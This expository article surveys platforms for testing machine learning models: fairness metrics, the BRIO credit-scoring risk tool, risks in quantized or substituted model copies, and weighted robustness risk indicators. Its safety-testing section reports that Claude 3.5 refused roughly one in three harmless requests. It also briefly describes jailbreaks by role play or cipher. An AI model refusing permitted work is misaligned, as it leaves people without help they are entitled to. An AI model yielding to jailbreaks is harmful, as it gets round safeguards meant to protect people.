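# Evaluation and risk-assessment platforms for machine learning systems

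## What these platforms test, and what counts as a copy

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data. A bank's credit model learns from past loans which kinds of applicant tend to repay. A language model, the kind behind a chatbot, learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so reading the code reveals little about how the model will treat a new applicant or question, and people have to test the model to find out. Evaluation and risk-assessment platforms are software that runs a set of tests on a model, stores the results and reports them as scores, grades or estimates of risk.

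The people who test a model often did not build it. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, compare them to home inspectors, who may know little about how a house was built but can still measure its condition. Unlike a house, though, a model is easy to retrain, shrink or move to another company's computers, and the version people end up using may differ from the one that was tested. Testers therefore need to work out both how to measure a model's behaviour and how to tell whether the measurements still hold for a copy.

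### From test data to verdict

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, does not vet the entries in its public *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. One of the simplest tools listed there checks a table of decisions for bias. The user uploads the table and selects the columns that hold the outcome and a sensitive attribute, such as sex. The tool calculates each group's approval rate and the demographic parity difference, which is the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Suppose a bank uploads a credit model's decisions on 1,000 test applicants, and the model approved 480 of the 800 in group A and 110 of the 200 in group B. The rates are 60% and 55%, so the difference is 0.05.

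To turn that number into a pass or fail, the bank needs a threshold, the value at which a measured difference or failure rate counts as a violation. The model passes at a threshold of 0.10 but fails at 0.04 on the same data. Some fields have fixed thresholds (a blood sugar level below 140 mg/dL is normal), but Piorkowski and colleagues note that for most models the acceptable value depends on the use. A business that loses little to fraud, for example, can accept a weaker fraud detector. Laws don't always set a threshold either. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its rule gave no threshold for compliance. The choice of metric is also open, since researchers have proposed more than 70 for fairness alone.

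Testing a chatbot follows the same path, with the added difficulty of grading free text. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, sets out the usual steps. The evaluator sends the model a set of test items (single questions or problems), preferably several times each, because the same question can draw different answers. If a simple rule cannot grade the answers, a second language model grades them against a written rubric, and people check a sample of its grades. The evaluator keeps the full logs, records the model version, provider and settings, and reports the uncertainty of the result.

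That last step matters because a test score is only an estimate. If a chatbot refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and each request is an independent draw, the standard error of the 90% is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The true rate could easily be 85% or 95%, so a verdict that depends on a threshold of 88% is close to a guess. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency, describes consistent practices in this area as only beginning to emerge.

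A platform usually runs many such tests and has to put their results on one scale. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that runs 46 tests in nine groups and converts every result to a number between 0 and 1. Most of these numbers are the share of answers that meet the test's criterion. One fairness test uses Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (a prediction has no association with, say, race) to 1 (complete association). The platform reports 1 − V for this test so that higher is always better. Each group's score is the plain average of its tests.

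### Safety, robustness and fairness

A safety test measures whether a model causes harm or helps to cause it. For a loan model, the tester might count how often it approves loans that borrowers could not repay. For a chatbot, the tester sends requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for a weapon, and counts how often the chatbot complies. A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on that test, so platforms also send harmless requests, many of them worded to sound alarming. The two scores can differ widely. Deniz and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 a score of 99.3 out of 100 for safety alignment, the best in their top 20, but only 67.2 on the harmless requests, roughly one in three of which it refused.

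A robustness test measures whether a model keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately altered. A tester can change an applicant's stated income by a trivial amount and see whether the loan decision changes. For text, a tester can add typing errors, and *The Explabox* (2024), a toolkit from the Dutch national police, measures how far they lower a model's performance. Deliberate alteration is harder to test because attackers can choose from so many kinds. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a chatbot's refusals, perhaps through role play or by putting the request into a cipher. Jailbreaks concern both safety and robustness, but aiXamine counts them under robustness. On its jailbreak tests, the average gap between a model's best and worst category was 47 points, so a model that withstands one style of attack may fail easily against another.

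A fairness test measures whether a model treats groups, or similar individuals, differently without good reason. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a good reason. A lender may favour applicants with higher salaries, for example, but not those from a particular ethnic group. The approval rates above are a test of groups, while a test of individuals would submit the same application twice with only the sex changed. For chatbots, the OECD catalogue lists EduFair-Bench, in which a language model tutors a simulated student through maths, physics and chemistry problems. The student's gender, first language and immigration background vary from run to run, and a judge model scores the teaching.

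A model's trustworthiness is the set of properties, chiefly these three, for which somebody has tested the model and accepted it.

### Why a failure rate is not yet a risk

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences are. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

risk = likelihood × damage

A bank's chatbot might give wrong opening hours in 5% of its answers about opening hours and wrong repayment advice in 0.1% of its answers about loans. Each wrong answer about opening hours costs the customer €10 in wasted travel, and each wrong answer about repayment costs €2,000. The expected loss is then €0.50 per answer about opening hours and €2 per answer about loans, so the loan errors carry four times the risk although they are fifty times rarer.

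Likelihood is also hard to estimate, because the failure rate on test items may differ from the rate in use. A test may consist entirely of attacks that ordinary users never attempt. On the other hand, an attacker can keep trying. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation. A test that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that red teams, groups of testers who hunt for a system's weaknesses, often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources. Even 300 independent trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%.

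### Libraries, runners, suites and risk tools

People use the word "platform" for several kinds of software. One is a library of metrics, a collection of ready-made functions that a programmer calls one at a time. Fairlearn, which does the arithmetic in the bias checker above, is an example. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes another library, with over eighty methods of attacking or defending a model. The user of a library supplies the test data and sets the threshold. Another kind of platform is a test runner, which sends the items to the model, handles errors, grades the answers and keeps the logs. NAAIMES gives Inspect and Moonshot as examples.

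A benchmark suite with published scores fixes the tests in advance, so readers can compare models without running them. TrustLLM, for example, draws on more than 30 datasets and ranks 16 models on a public leaderboard. Because the tests are fixed, however, a model trained on the questions may get an inflated score. A risk-assessment tool estimates risk from test results, as the BRIO tool does for unfairness in credit scoring. This requires some account of how much each failure matters. These categories can overlap, as with aiXamine, a test runner that also publishes scores for more than 120 models.

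In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale and colleagues (2024) catalogued 435 audit tools, not all of them software, and interviewed 35 practitioners. They sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit, but most fall into just two. 194 tools help auditors set standards, many of them checklists or statements of principle, and 126 analyse a model's performance, as these platforms do. Only 43 help auditors discover harms, 14 support advocacy for people whom a system has harmed, and 2 help communicate an audit's results. Some practitioners found the existing templates too narrowly focused on fairness.

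Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, found a similar imbalance among the 938 tools in the OECD catalogue in July 2025. Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness, and few tools dealt with explaining decisions, security or environmental impact. They used the catalogue's labels without checking them, so the counts show what the tools are meant for, not how well they work. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop paper, reports that evaluation tools often work in only one language, and that the same models performed markedly better in some languages than in others when tested in six.

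### What the tester can reach

Access was among the difficulties that practitioners mentioned most often to Ojewale and colleagues. A tester must at least be able to send inputs and read outputs. That is enough for every test described so far, and it is normally the only access outsiders have to a commercial chatbot. A test run this way covers more than the model. Deniz and colleagues left the providers' content filters on because users encounter them too, so a good score may be partly due to the filters.

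Other tests need the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers. With the weights, a tester can calculate which small change to an input will do the most damage, instead of searching by trial and error as an outsider must. The tester can also look at the model's internal activity, as the aiXamine team did to explain a failure it had found in its output tests. Still other tests need the training data, because an auditor cannot otherwise see that a credit model learned from very few applicants of one group, or that the records reflect past loan officers' prejudice.

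### Kinds of copy

The original is the model whose behaviour somebody has examined and which serves as the standard of comparison. A copy is any model meant to be used in place of the original. Some copies share only their purpose with the original.

A bank that refits its credit model every year on new loans produces a copy by running the same algorithm on different data. If it replaces a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) with a neural network trained on the old data, it produces a copy that uses a different algorithm. The internals of the tree and the network are not comparable, so the two models can be compared only by testing their outputs.

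Other copies exist to save money. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, but 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so the software has to round every weight heavily. Pruning deletes weights, or whole blocks of them, that seem to contribute little. Distillation trains a new model, called the student, to imitate the answers of the original, called the teacher. The student is usually smaller and need not inherit any of the teacher's weights.

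Other copies should differ only in where they run. A provider is a company that runs models on its own machines for customers, and an endpoint is a network address at which the provider answers requests with a named model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, many providers can offer the same model, but NAAIMES warns that they may serve it "with materially different capabilities". A provider may have quantized the weights, or may have a bug in the software that runs them or a mistake in the chat template, the formatting that marks where a user's message begins and ends.

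The last case is substitution, in which a provider answers requests with a different model from the one named, such as a cheaper one. A customer who sees only the returned text has no direct way to notice. Comparing single answers does not help much, because an honest provider's answers also vary. Even at a "temperature" of zero, where a model should always choose its most likely next word, the way a provider batches requests can change the output. Detecting a substitute therefore requires a statistical comparison of many answers.

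### Why results do not carry over

In the earlier example, the bank's credit model approved 60% of group A and 55% of group B and passed with a threshold of 0.10. The bank now quantizes the model, and the copy makes the same decision as the original on 970 of the 1,000 test applications. Of the other 30, the copy approves 10 applicants from group A whom the original rejected, and rejects 20 from group B whom the original approved. In this example, 15 of the changes correct a mistake and 15 introduce one.

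| | Original | Quantized copy |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 480 of 800 (60%) | 490 of 800 (61.25%) |
| Approved in group B | 110 of 200 (55%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.05 | 0.1625 |
| Correct decisions | 850 of 1,000 | 850 of 1,000 |
| Verdict at a threshold of 0.10 | pass | fail |

The copy agrees with the original 97% of the time and is equally accurate, but it fails the fairness test. The changed decisions need not be spread evenly over the two groups, because rounding errors matter most for applicants near the boundary between approval and rejection, and one group may have more of its members there.

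The numbers in that example are invented, but Deniz and colleagues measured a much larger loss in real models. When developers distilled the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller existing model, the smaller model's score for robustness to altered inputs fell from 56.9 to 2.6. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 67.2. The tests are mostly questions with two or three possible answers, and guessing would score far above 2.6, so some of the fall may come from replies that the scoring software could not read as answers. Whatever the cause, a company that relied on either original model's score would have badly misjudged the distilled model.

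NAAIMES advises evaluators to guard against faulty copies by comparing a small first batch of results with the developer's published scores and investigating any substantial discrepancy. The batch may be as small as two to five items. This comparison could expose a collapse like the distilled model's, provided the developer had published a robustness score. It would not flag the bank's quantized model, whose accuracy matches the original's to the last decimal.

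## BRIO: scoring the risk that a credit model is unfair

A lender checking its credit model for bias usually has several sensitive attributes to consider, and each may show a gap of a different size. BRIO, a tool from the University of Milan, runs a comparison for each attribute and combines the failures into one number between 0 and 1, which its developers call the risk that the model behaves unfairly. The name stands for Bias, Risk and Opacity, after a research project that ran from June 2022 to May 2025 (University of Milan, *BIAS, RISK, OPACITY in AI*). The company MIRAI now develops the tool, according to *BRIO*, Politecnico di Torino's notice for a July 2025 seminar.

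The European Banking Authority expects models used in lending to protect groups from discrimination. *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool* (Coraglia, Genco and colleagues, 2024) applies BRIO to German Credit, a public data set often used in research on lending. The data set has 1,000 records, each with 20 input variables, such as age, savings and credit history, and a label for whether the person defaulted. In these records, women, younger people and foreign workers defaulted more often than men, older people and domestic workers.

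The researchers trained a scorecard, a model that sorts each variable into bands and awards points for each band. Its area under the curve was 0.8, so a randomly chosen person who repaid has an 80% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen defaulter. They counted a score of 550 or more as good and treated gender, age (in four bands) and foreign-worker status as sensitive. BRIO needs only the applicants' data and the model's decisions, so it works on any kind of model.

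### Measuring the gap

BRIO can compare a model's decisions with an ideal that the user supplies. It does this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

P is the ideal distribution of outcomes, Q is the model's distribution, and the sum runs over the outcomes x, here approval and rejection. Suppose a bank wants to approve 80% of every age group, but its model approves 60% of the youngest. The divergence is 0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.4), or 0.132. Swapping P and Q gives 0.151, so the order matters. The divergence can be infinite, for example if the model never approves anyone in a group. BRIO therefore rescales it to 1 − exp(−D), which lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.124 here.

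Often nobody can say what the ideal approval rate is, and the user can only compare groups with each other. Neither group is the standard in that case, so BRIO uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats them alike. It measures each group's distance from the midpoint between them and takes the average:

D_JS(P ‖ Q) = ½ · D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · D_KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

If the model approves 80% of men and 60% of women, the midpoint is 70%. The men's distance from it is 0.037 and the women's is 0.033, so the divergence, which is their average, is about 0.035. An attribute with more than two groups needs one comparison per pair, so the four age bands need six. The user chooses whether BRIO reports the largest, the smallest or the average of these comparisons. The average can hide one badly treated group when the others are treated similarly.

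### The automatic threshold

A divergence of 0.035 means little until somebody decides how much is too much. The user can set the threshold by hand or let BRIO calculate it:

ε = (n_C · n_D) · m + (1 − n_C · n_D) · M

Here m and M are the lowest and highest thresholds allowed, n_C is the number of groups and n_D is the number of people in them. *BRIOxAlkemy* (Coraglia, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of the tool, in which the range is 0.005 to 0.0275 if the user asks for high rigour and 0.0275 to 0.05 for low rigour. The threshold is stricter when there are more people, because their approval rates are less noisy. It is also stricter when there are more groups, because a bias may be spread thinly over many of them. The software must first scale the product of n_C and n_D to between 0 and 1, because the raw counts for two groups with 1,000 people between them would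 give a threshold of about −45. A scaled product of 0.5 at high rigour gives a threshold of 0.01625.

The example's 0.035 exceeds any high-rigour threshold but only some low-rigour ones, so a gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates may pass. When approval rates are near 50%, a Jensen-Shannon threshold of 0.005 allows a gap of about 8 points, 0.0275 about 19 points, and 0.05 about 26 points.

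The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of rigour. The 2023 version also offers total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no decision is the gap in approval rates, and compares it with a threshold from the same range. The bank's quantized model from the previous section approved 61.25% of group A and 45% of group B. Its total variation distance is 0.1625, a violation at every automatic threshold, but its Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.019, which passes at every low-rigour threshold.

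### Explaining a gap away

A gap in approval rates between men and women may come from a factor that a lender can legitimately consider, such as savings. Suppose a model approves 90% of applicants with savings and 40% of those without, whatever their sex. If 400 of 500 men have savings but only 200 of 500 women do, the model approves 80% of the men and 60% of the women. BRIO would flag the overall gap, then compare men with women among savers and among non-savers, and find no difference in either group.

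Coraglia and colleagues ran the 2023 version of BRIO on data about credit card customers in Taiwan. They found that the distance between the model's results for men and women varied a lot with the customers' repayment status, which an overall comparison cannot show.

The user has to judge whether a feature justifies a gap. If women have less in savings because employers paid them less, the model passes that disadvantage on, and comparing women and men with similar savings will not reveal it. For the German Credit dataset, Coraglia and colleagues chose six features they considered relevant and legitimate, including checking account status, credit history, savings and property.

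The size of the data set also limits these checks. Five of the six features allow 900 combinations of values, and the data set has only 1,000 people. By default the 2023 version skips subgroups with fewer than 30 members, so it could test very few full combinations. The 2024 run also produced warnings that some nationality groups were empty, and the researchers concluded that the subgroups, which partly explained the gender gap, could not explain the nationality gap. But a subgroup with no foreign workers or no domestic workers provides no evidence of how the model would treat the missing group.

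### From violations to a risk score

Each sensitive attribute gets a hazard value, which BRIO builds up from the overall comparison and all the subgroup comparisons. For attribute i, with comparisons numbered j:

R_i = Σ_j δ · q · ∛ε · ∛|e| · w

- δ is 1 if the comparison is a violation and 0 if it is not, so only violations count.
- q is the share of all the people in the data who belong to the groups compared. A gap that affects everybody counts ten times as much as the same gap in a tenth of the data.
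- ε is the threshold. Exceeding a lenient threshold counts for more than exceeding a strict one.
- e is the distance between the divergence and the threshold.
- w is a weight that depends on whether the user cares more about group or individual fairness.

The formula uses cube roots because ε and e are typically two or three orders of magnitude smaller than the other factors. The cube root of 0.001 is 0.1, so the scaling makes them comparable. It also reduces large differences, since exceeding the threshold by eight times as much adds only twice as much hazard.

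BRIO uses its subgroups to approximate the distinction between group and individual fairness. The group setting makes w larger when few features define the subgroups, as when all men are compared with all women, while the individual setting makes w larger when many features define them. A man and a woman with the same savings, credit history and property are nearly alike, so comparing them comes close to comparing individuals. The individual setting is still a weaker test than submitting the same application twice with only the sex changed, because people in a subgroup can differ in any feature the user left out.

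In the savings example, the overall comparison covers everyone, so q is 1. The divergence exceeds the threshold of 0.01 by 0.025, and the hazard is 0.215 × 0.292 × w, or 0.063w. The subgroups add nothing to the hazard, so explaining a gap through subgroups keeps the hazard from growing but does not remove it. The 2024 paper describes w only in words, so recomputing its hazards requires the code.

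BRIO's total risk is the average of the hazards over all the tests:

risk = (1/n) · Σ R_i

The developers present the score as a version of likelihood times damage, but it does not measure how being refused a loan affects a person. A wrongly refused mortgage counts the same as a wrongly refused loan for a television. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which reanalyses data on automated résumé screening, argues that a fairness assessment must include both the severity of the consequences and the uncertainty of the estimate. BRIO's score includes neither, so it is better read as an index of how many people the gaps affect and how large the gaps are.

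### The German Credit results

Coraglia and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the automatic threshold at high rigour. They ran BRIO once on the model's decisions and once on the defaults recorded in the data, treating the defaults as a perfect model's decisions. The hazards below use the group setting. The individual setting changes only the model's gender hazard, to 0.00232.

| | Data | Model | Change |
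|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.00165 | 0.00226 | +37% |
| Age | 0.00617 | 0.00946 | +53% |
| Nationality | 0.01054 | 0.00720 | −32% |
| Plain mean of the three | 0.00612 | 0.00631 | +3% |
| Total risk as published | 0.00566 | 0.00584 | +3% |

Under the formula, each total should be the plain mean of the three hazards, but both published totals are about 7% lower. The paper calls the hazards "examples of the partial results", so the totals may include tests that it does not list, or the software may apply a step that the formula omits. The discrepancy does not change the result of the comparison between model and data.

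The researchers conclude from that comparison that the model is generally fair, because it adds little to the bias already in the data. The separate hazards seem less reassuring. The model widened the disparities by gender and age, and the total barely changed only because the disparity by nationality shrank. A young woman who is refused a loan does not benefit when the model treats foreign workers less harshly. Nationality was also the attribute with the empty groups.

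The difference between the totals, 0.00018, may also be noise. If 300 of the 1,000 people are women and about 70% of each sex are approved, the standard error of the gap in approval rates is 3 percentage points. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, trained models on 25 random splits of German Credit and found that fairness results varied substantially more than on two larger data sets. BRIO's totals include no estimate of this variation.

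### When the data are the standard

One argument for judging a model against its data is that the comparison isolates any disparity the model adds. If one group really does default more often, an accurate model will give it lower scores. Coraglia and colleagues partly accept the data's disparities, because these may reflect real differences in repayment, but warn that the comparison becomes less reliable when some groups are poorly represented.

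The German Credit dataset is a poor standard for judging a model's fairness. Buda, Coraglia and colleagues point out in *Bias Amplification Chains in ML-based Systems with an Application to Credit Scoring* that its records date from 1973 to 1975, 70% of the people in it are men, and every woman in it is married. A model that is no worse than these data keeps whatever disadvantages West German borrowers faced fifty years ago. BRIO could test the data themselves by comparing them with an ideal, but the bank would then have to say what approval rates it considers fair.

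Buda and colleagues also show how much the result depends on the settings. They ran BRIO on the same data, again with a scorecard, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and high rigour, but with different age bands and only two features for the subgroup checks. The hazard for gender was 0 in the data and 0.1673 in the model, so they concluded that the model had introduced a new bias. In the earlier analysis, the gender hazards were 0.00165 and 0.00226, and the model was judged generally fair. Buda and colleagues note that a hazard of 0 means only that every gap was below the threshold, not that there was perfect balance. A small change in a gap near the threshold can therefore raise the hazard above 0.

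The formula has other properties that make scores hard to compare. Because the total is an average over attributes, adding a fourth attribute with no violations would cut it by a quarter, even though the model's decisions stayed the same. A stricter threshold also does not always raise the hazard. For the divergence of 0.035, thresholds of 0.03 and 0.005 both give a hazard of about 0.053 before weighting, because the divergence exceeds the second threshold by more but the formula counts that threshold for less. A score such as 0.00584 therefore cannot be interpreted on its own, but it can be used to rank two models, or two versions of one model, if the data, attributes, subgroups, distance, threshold and weights are all the same.

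### Fairness against profit

The score of 550 that separates good from bad was itself a choice, and Coraglia and colleagues tested what happens when it moves. They estimated the lender's profit as the interest from accepted customers who repay, minus provisions, the money set aside for losses:

provisions = total credit × bad rate × 0.2

The bad rate is the share of accepted customers with a recorded default, and 0.2 is the fraction of those customers assumed to default again. On €1 million of loans with a bad rate of 10%, provisions are €20,000. If the other €900,000 earns 5% interest, the profit after provisions is €25,000.

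Neither profit nor the difference in risk between model and data rose or fell steadily as the cut-off increased. The researchers judged that a cut-off of around 620 gave a very good balance between the two. This is a useful way to look for an easy improvement, because a lender can change a cut-off without retraining the model. But a higher cut-off means fewer loans, and rejecting everybody would remove all gaps between groups. The researchers also say that the fraction of 0.2 is a strong simplification, and a bank would need to check the new cut-off on applicants whose data was not used to choose it.

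### What decisions alone cannot show

BRIO's comparisons between groups are a form of demographic parity, which looks only at approval rates. Equal opportunity requires a model to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) writes it as a difference between groups a and d, where ŷ is the decision, y the true outcome and + the favourable value of each:

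equal opportunity difference = Pr(ŷ = + | a, y = +) − Pr(ŷ = + | d, y = +)

Without the condition y = +, the same formula gives the demographic parity difference.

Suppose 80% of men and 60% of women would repay, and a perfect model approves exactly those people. Its equal opportunity difference is 0, but its demographic parity difference is 0.2, and BRIO would flag it at high rigour. Bellamy and colleagues cite a proof that no model can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Demographic parity is easier to measure in practice because it doesn't require true outcomes, and a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

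AI Fairness 360, a library from IBM, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, calculate both kinds of metric and let the user choose between them. AI Fairness 360 had 71 metrics at its release. It also has nine algorithms for reducing bias, one of which reweights the training examples so that group and outcome are no longer linked. Fairlearn can set a separate cut-off for each group (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, *Fairlearn*, 2023). The 2023 version of BRIO had no such remedies, although the University of Milan lists a 2025 book chapter on using BRIO to detect and mitigate bias in credit scoring. BRIO adds the subgroup search and the single score. Weerts and colleagues are wary of such verdicts. They hold that no tool can guarantee fairness and that the right response to an assessment is sometimes not to deploy the system. The familiar limit of 0.1 for the demographic parity difference is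 only a research convention, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026).

A study by CRIF, a credit information company whose staff also worked on the 2024 paper, shows how far the two kinds of metric can diverge. In *Comparing Credit Risk Estimates in the Gen-AI Era*, Lavecchia, Fadanelli and colleagues (2025) had an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o judge 300 German Credit applicants after reading examples of past cases. They compared eight variants of this method with conventional models. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, had a BRIO risk of 0.131, while the GPT-4o variants ranged from 0.064 to 0.131. The researchers concluded that the language model reduced bias overall.

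They also calculated the equalized odds difference, which compares groups' approval rates separately among people who would repay and people who would default, and takes the larger gap. One GPT-4o variant had a BRIO risk of only 0.077, but its equalized odds difference was 0.473 for age and 0.614 for foreign workers. Logistic regression had a much higher BRIO risk but was fairer on both attributes by this measure, with differences of 0.231 and 0.455.

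The variant with the lowest BRIO risk, 0.064, classified only 53% of applicants correctly, while labelling every applicant low-risk would have been correct about 70% of the time. Poor predictions can lower the score because a model that barely distinguishes between applicants also barely distinguishes between groups. Deciding by coin toss would give a BRIO risk of zero, apart from chance differences.

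## Key risk indicators and Dioptra: measuring robustness under stated conditions

BRIO's score does not account for how much harm a wrong decision causes. In *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020) proposed a score that weights each error by the damage it causes and each set of conditions by its likelihood. They worked at Neurocat, a German company that tests AI systems, and at the carmaker Volkswagen. Their main example is the vision system of a self-driving car.

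A common existing measure of robustness averages the size of the smallest change to each input that makes the model misclassify it. A low average means that the model is fragile, but it doesn't show how often such changes occur or how serious the resulting mistakes are. The framework of Schwerdtner and colleagues accounts for both and covers three kinds of input problem. Random corruption is noise unrelated to the model, such as rain on a lens or a faulty sensor. Distribution shift is a change in the environment, as when a car trained on pictures of sunny motorways has to drive through a snowy town. An adversarial perturbation is a change designed to cause an error, such as a sticker on a stop sign. The attacker does not need access to the car's model, because a change that causes errors in one network often causes them in others that do a similar task.

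### From scenarios to a risk

The risk of using a model f is the average damage over all the inputs and perturbations it will meet:

ρ = E_x E_δ [ L( f(x + δ) ) ]

Here x is an input, such as a camera image, δ is a perturbation, and E is an average weighted by probability. The loss function, L, measures the damage the model's output would cause. The number of wrongly labelled pixels would be a poor loss function for a car's vision system, because missing a pedestrian on the road is worse than missing one on the pavement, even if both errors involve the same number of pixels.

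Nobody can run the model on every possible image, so the tester takes a sample of images and perturbations and averages the damage. The framework does this separately for each situation, such as city driving in fog. The result for one situation is a key risk indicator, and the total risk is a weighted sum of the indicators:

ρ = Σ α_i · ρ_i, where Σ α_i = 1

The weight α_i is the likelihood of situation i. Testing each situation separately lets the tester study rare ones in enough detail. If one street sign in 1,000 is altered, a random sample of 1,000 signs will contain about one altered sign, which is too few to estimate an error rate. The tester can instead run the model on 1,000 altered signs and weight the result by 0.001.

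The separate indicators also show where the risk comes from. Piorkowski and colleagues say a good summary metric should show how each part contributed to the total and reflect the context of use. If a car's total risk is high because of the rain indicator, its developers can check whether the training data contained too few rainy images.

### A more accurate model with a higher risk

Suppose a carmaker is choosing between two models that read street signs. An error causes 1 unit of damage in clear weather, when the driver usually notices it. It causes 10 units in fog and 100 units when somebody has altered a stop sign to look like a speed limit sign.

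| | Clear weather | Fog | Altered sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs per 1,000 | 900 | 99 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Damage per error | 1 | 10 | 100 | |
| Model A: error rate | 1% | 10% | 80% | 1.97% |
| Model A: key risk indicator | 0.01 | 1 | 80 | |
| Model A: damage per 1,000 signs | 9 | 99 | 80 | 188 |
| Model B: error rate | 2% | 4% | 30% | 2.23% |
| Model B: key risk indicator | 0.02 | 0.4 | 30 | |
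| Model B: damage per 1,000 signs | 18 | 39.6 | 30 | 87.6 |

Each indicator is the error rate multiplied by the damage per error. Model A makes fewer mistakes overall than model B, 19.7 per 1,000 signs compared with 22.3, but it carries more than twice the risk. Its advantage is in clear weather, where mistakes cause little damage.

### The experiment with 20 image classifiers

Schwerdtner and colleagues tried the framework on 20 residual networks, a common design for image recognition, with 72 or 114 layers. The networks sorted small photographs from CIFAR10, a public data set, into ten classes such as cats and trucks. Two were ordinary networks, and the other 18 were modified in ways meant to make them more robust. These included six produced by distillation, four trained on images with added random noise, and three trained on adversarial images.

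The researchers altered the test images in twelve ways. They imitated sensor problems by changing brightness and contrast, adding shadows and rotating the image. They also added three kinds of random noise, artificial rain and fog, and perturbations from three known attack algorithms. The loss was 1 if the perturbation changed the predicted class and 0 otherwise.

Training on noisy or otherwise altered images made the networks more robust to both random noise and attacks, by similar amounts. Replacing the usual training objective with one called guided complement entropy significantly improved robustness to attacks but had little effect on robustness to the other perturbations. A single overall score would not have shown this difference. The paper plots the risks but does not give their values, so it is hard to say how large the improvements were.

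The experiment tests how to calculate and combine the indicators more than it tests the idea of risk, because it treats every change of class as equally damaging and averages the indicators without estimating how likely each perturbation is. If the twelve perturbations count equally, the three attacks make up a quarter of the score, although the chance of an attack is only 0.1% in the researchers' own driving example. The researchers acknowledge that meaningful loss functions and realistic distributions of inputs still have to be developed for each application.

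A current project may supply some of these for cars. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, is developing a public data set and a testbed with difficult and adversarial road conditions. According to NCCoE's *Autonomous Vehicle Vision*, the aim is to measure how attacks affect the vehicle's decisions and safety as well as its perception.

### When the likelihoods are guesses

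A carmaker can look up how often a city has fog, but it has no comparable records of attacks on street signs. Past records would also be a poor guide, because an attack can spread quickly once people learn that it works.

The guessed frequency of altered signs can decide which model looks safer. Suppose a third model, C, has error rates of 0.5% in clear weather and 1% in fog, but misreads every altered sign. If one sign in 1,000 is altered, C's damage is 114 units and model B is the better choice. If one in 2,000 is altered, C's damage falls to 64 units and B's to 73, so C is better. Nobody could say in advance which frequency is right.

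Averages also mislead within a single scenario. Suppose a sticker fools the model in 2 of 1,000 positions on a sign. A randomly placed sticker causes an error 0.2% of the time, but an attacker who tries every position beforehand on a similar model may succeed every time. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) points out that ordinary testing assumes the training and test data come from the same distribution, whereas an attacker sends inputs from an unknown one.

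The usual measure for this situation is adversarial risk, which replaces the average over perturbations with a maximum:

ρ_adv = E_x [ max L( f(x + δ) ), over all δ in S ]

S is the set of changes that the attacker can make. If a misread sign counts as 1, the sticker example has an average-case risk of 0.002 and a worst-case risk of 1. Schwerdtner and colleagues treat adversarial risk as a special case of their formula, in which the worst perturbation is certain to occur. They consider it suitable for attacks but not for risk in general, because it leaves out how likely each perturbation is. That seems right, because an attacker looks for changes that the model finds difficult, while rain falls regardless of the model's weaknesses.

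A tester can therefore report the worst case separately, so that a small weight does not obscure it in the total. For model C, the report would list the error rate of 100% on altered signs next to the total risk. The tester can also do a sensitivity analysis, which means varying the uncertain likelihoods to see whether the conclusion changes. Trying new weights does not require running the model again, because the framework stores the damage for every combination of loss function, image and perturbation in one table, the risk tensor.

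The carmaker can be fairly confident that model B is safer than model A. Even if nobody ever alters a sign, B has the lower risk as long as fog affects more than about 1.6% of signs. The carmaker can't be as confident that B is safe enough, because the total damage depends heavily on how common altered signs are. If they make up 1% of signs instead of 0.1%, B's damage per 1,000 signs rises from 88 to 357 units.

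Worst-case results depend on the tester's choice of S. A model that withstands small changes to pixels may still fail against a large, colourful sticker. An attack algorithm may also miss the most damaging perturbation, so the measured worst case is a lower bound on the real one. Schwerdtner and colleagues observe that somebody typically publishes a successful attack on a new defence within a few months. Mathematical verification can rule out any error within a set limit, but the same researchers found in 2020 that it did not scale to industrial models without a loss of rigour.

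Finding a failure also doesn't show how many similar ones there are. A Clemson University project that began in April 2026 aims to map the boundaries of unsafe driving conditions, because current stress tests usually find only a few failures and don't establish how wide the range of unsafe conditions is.
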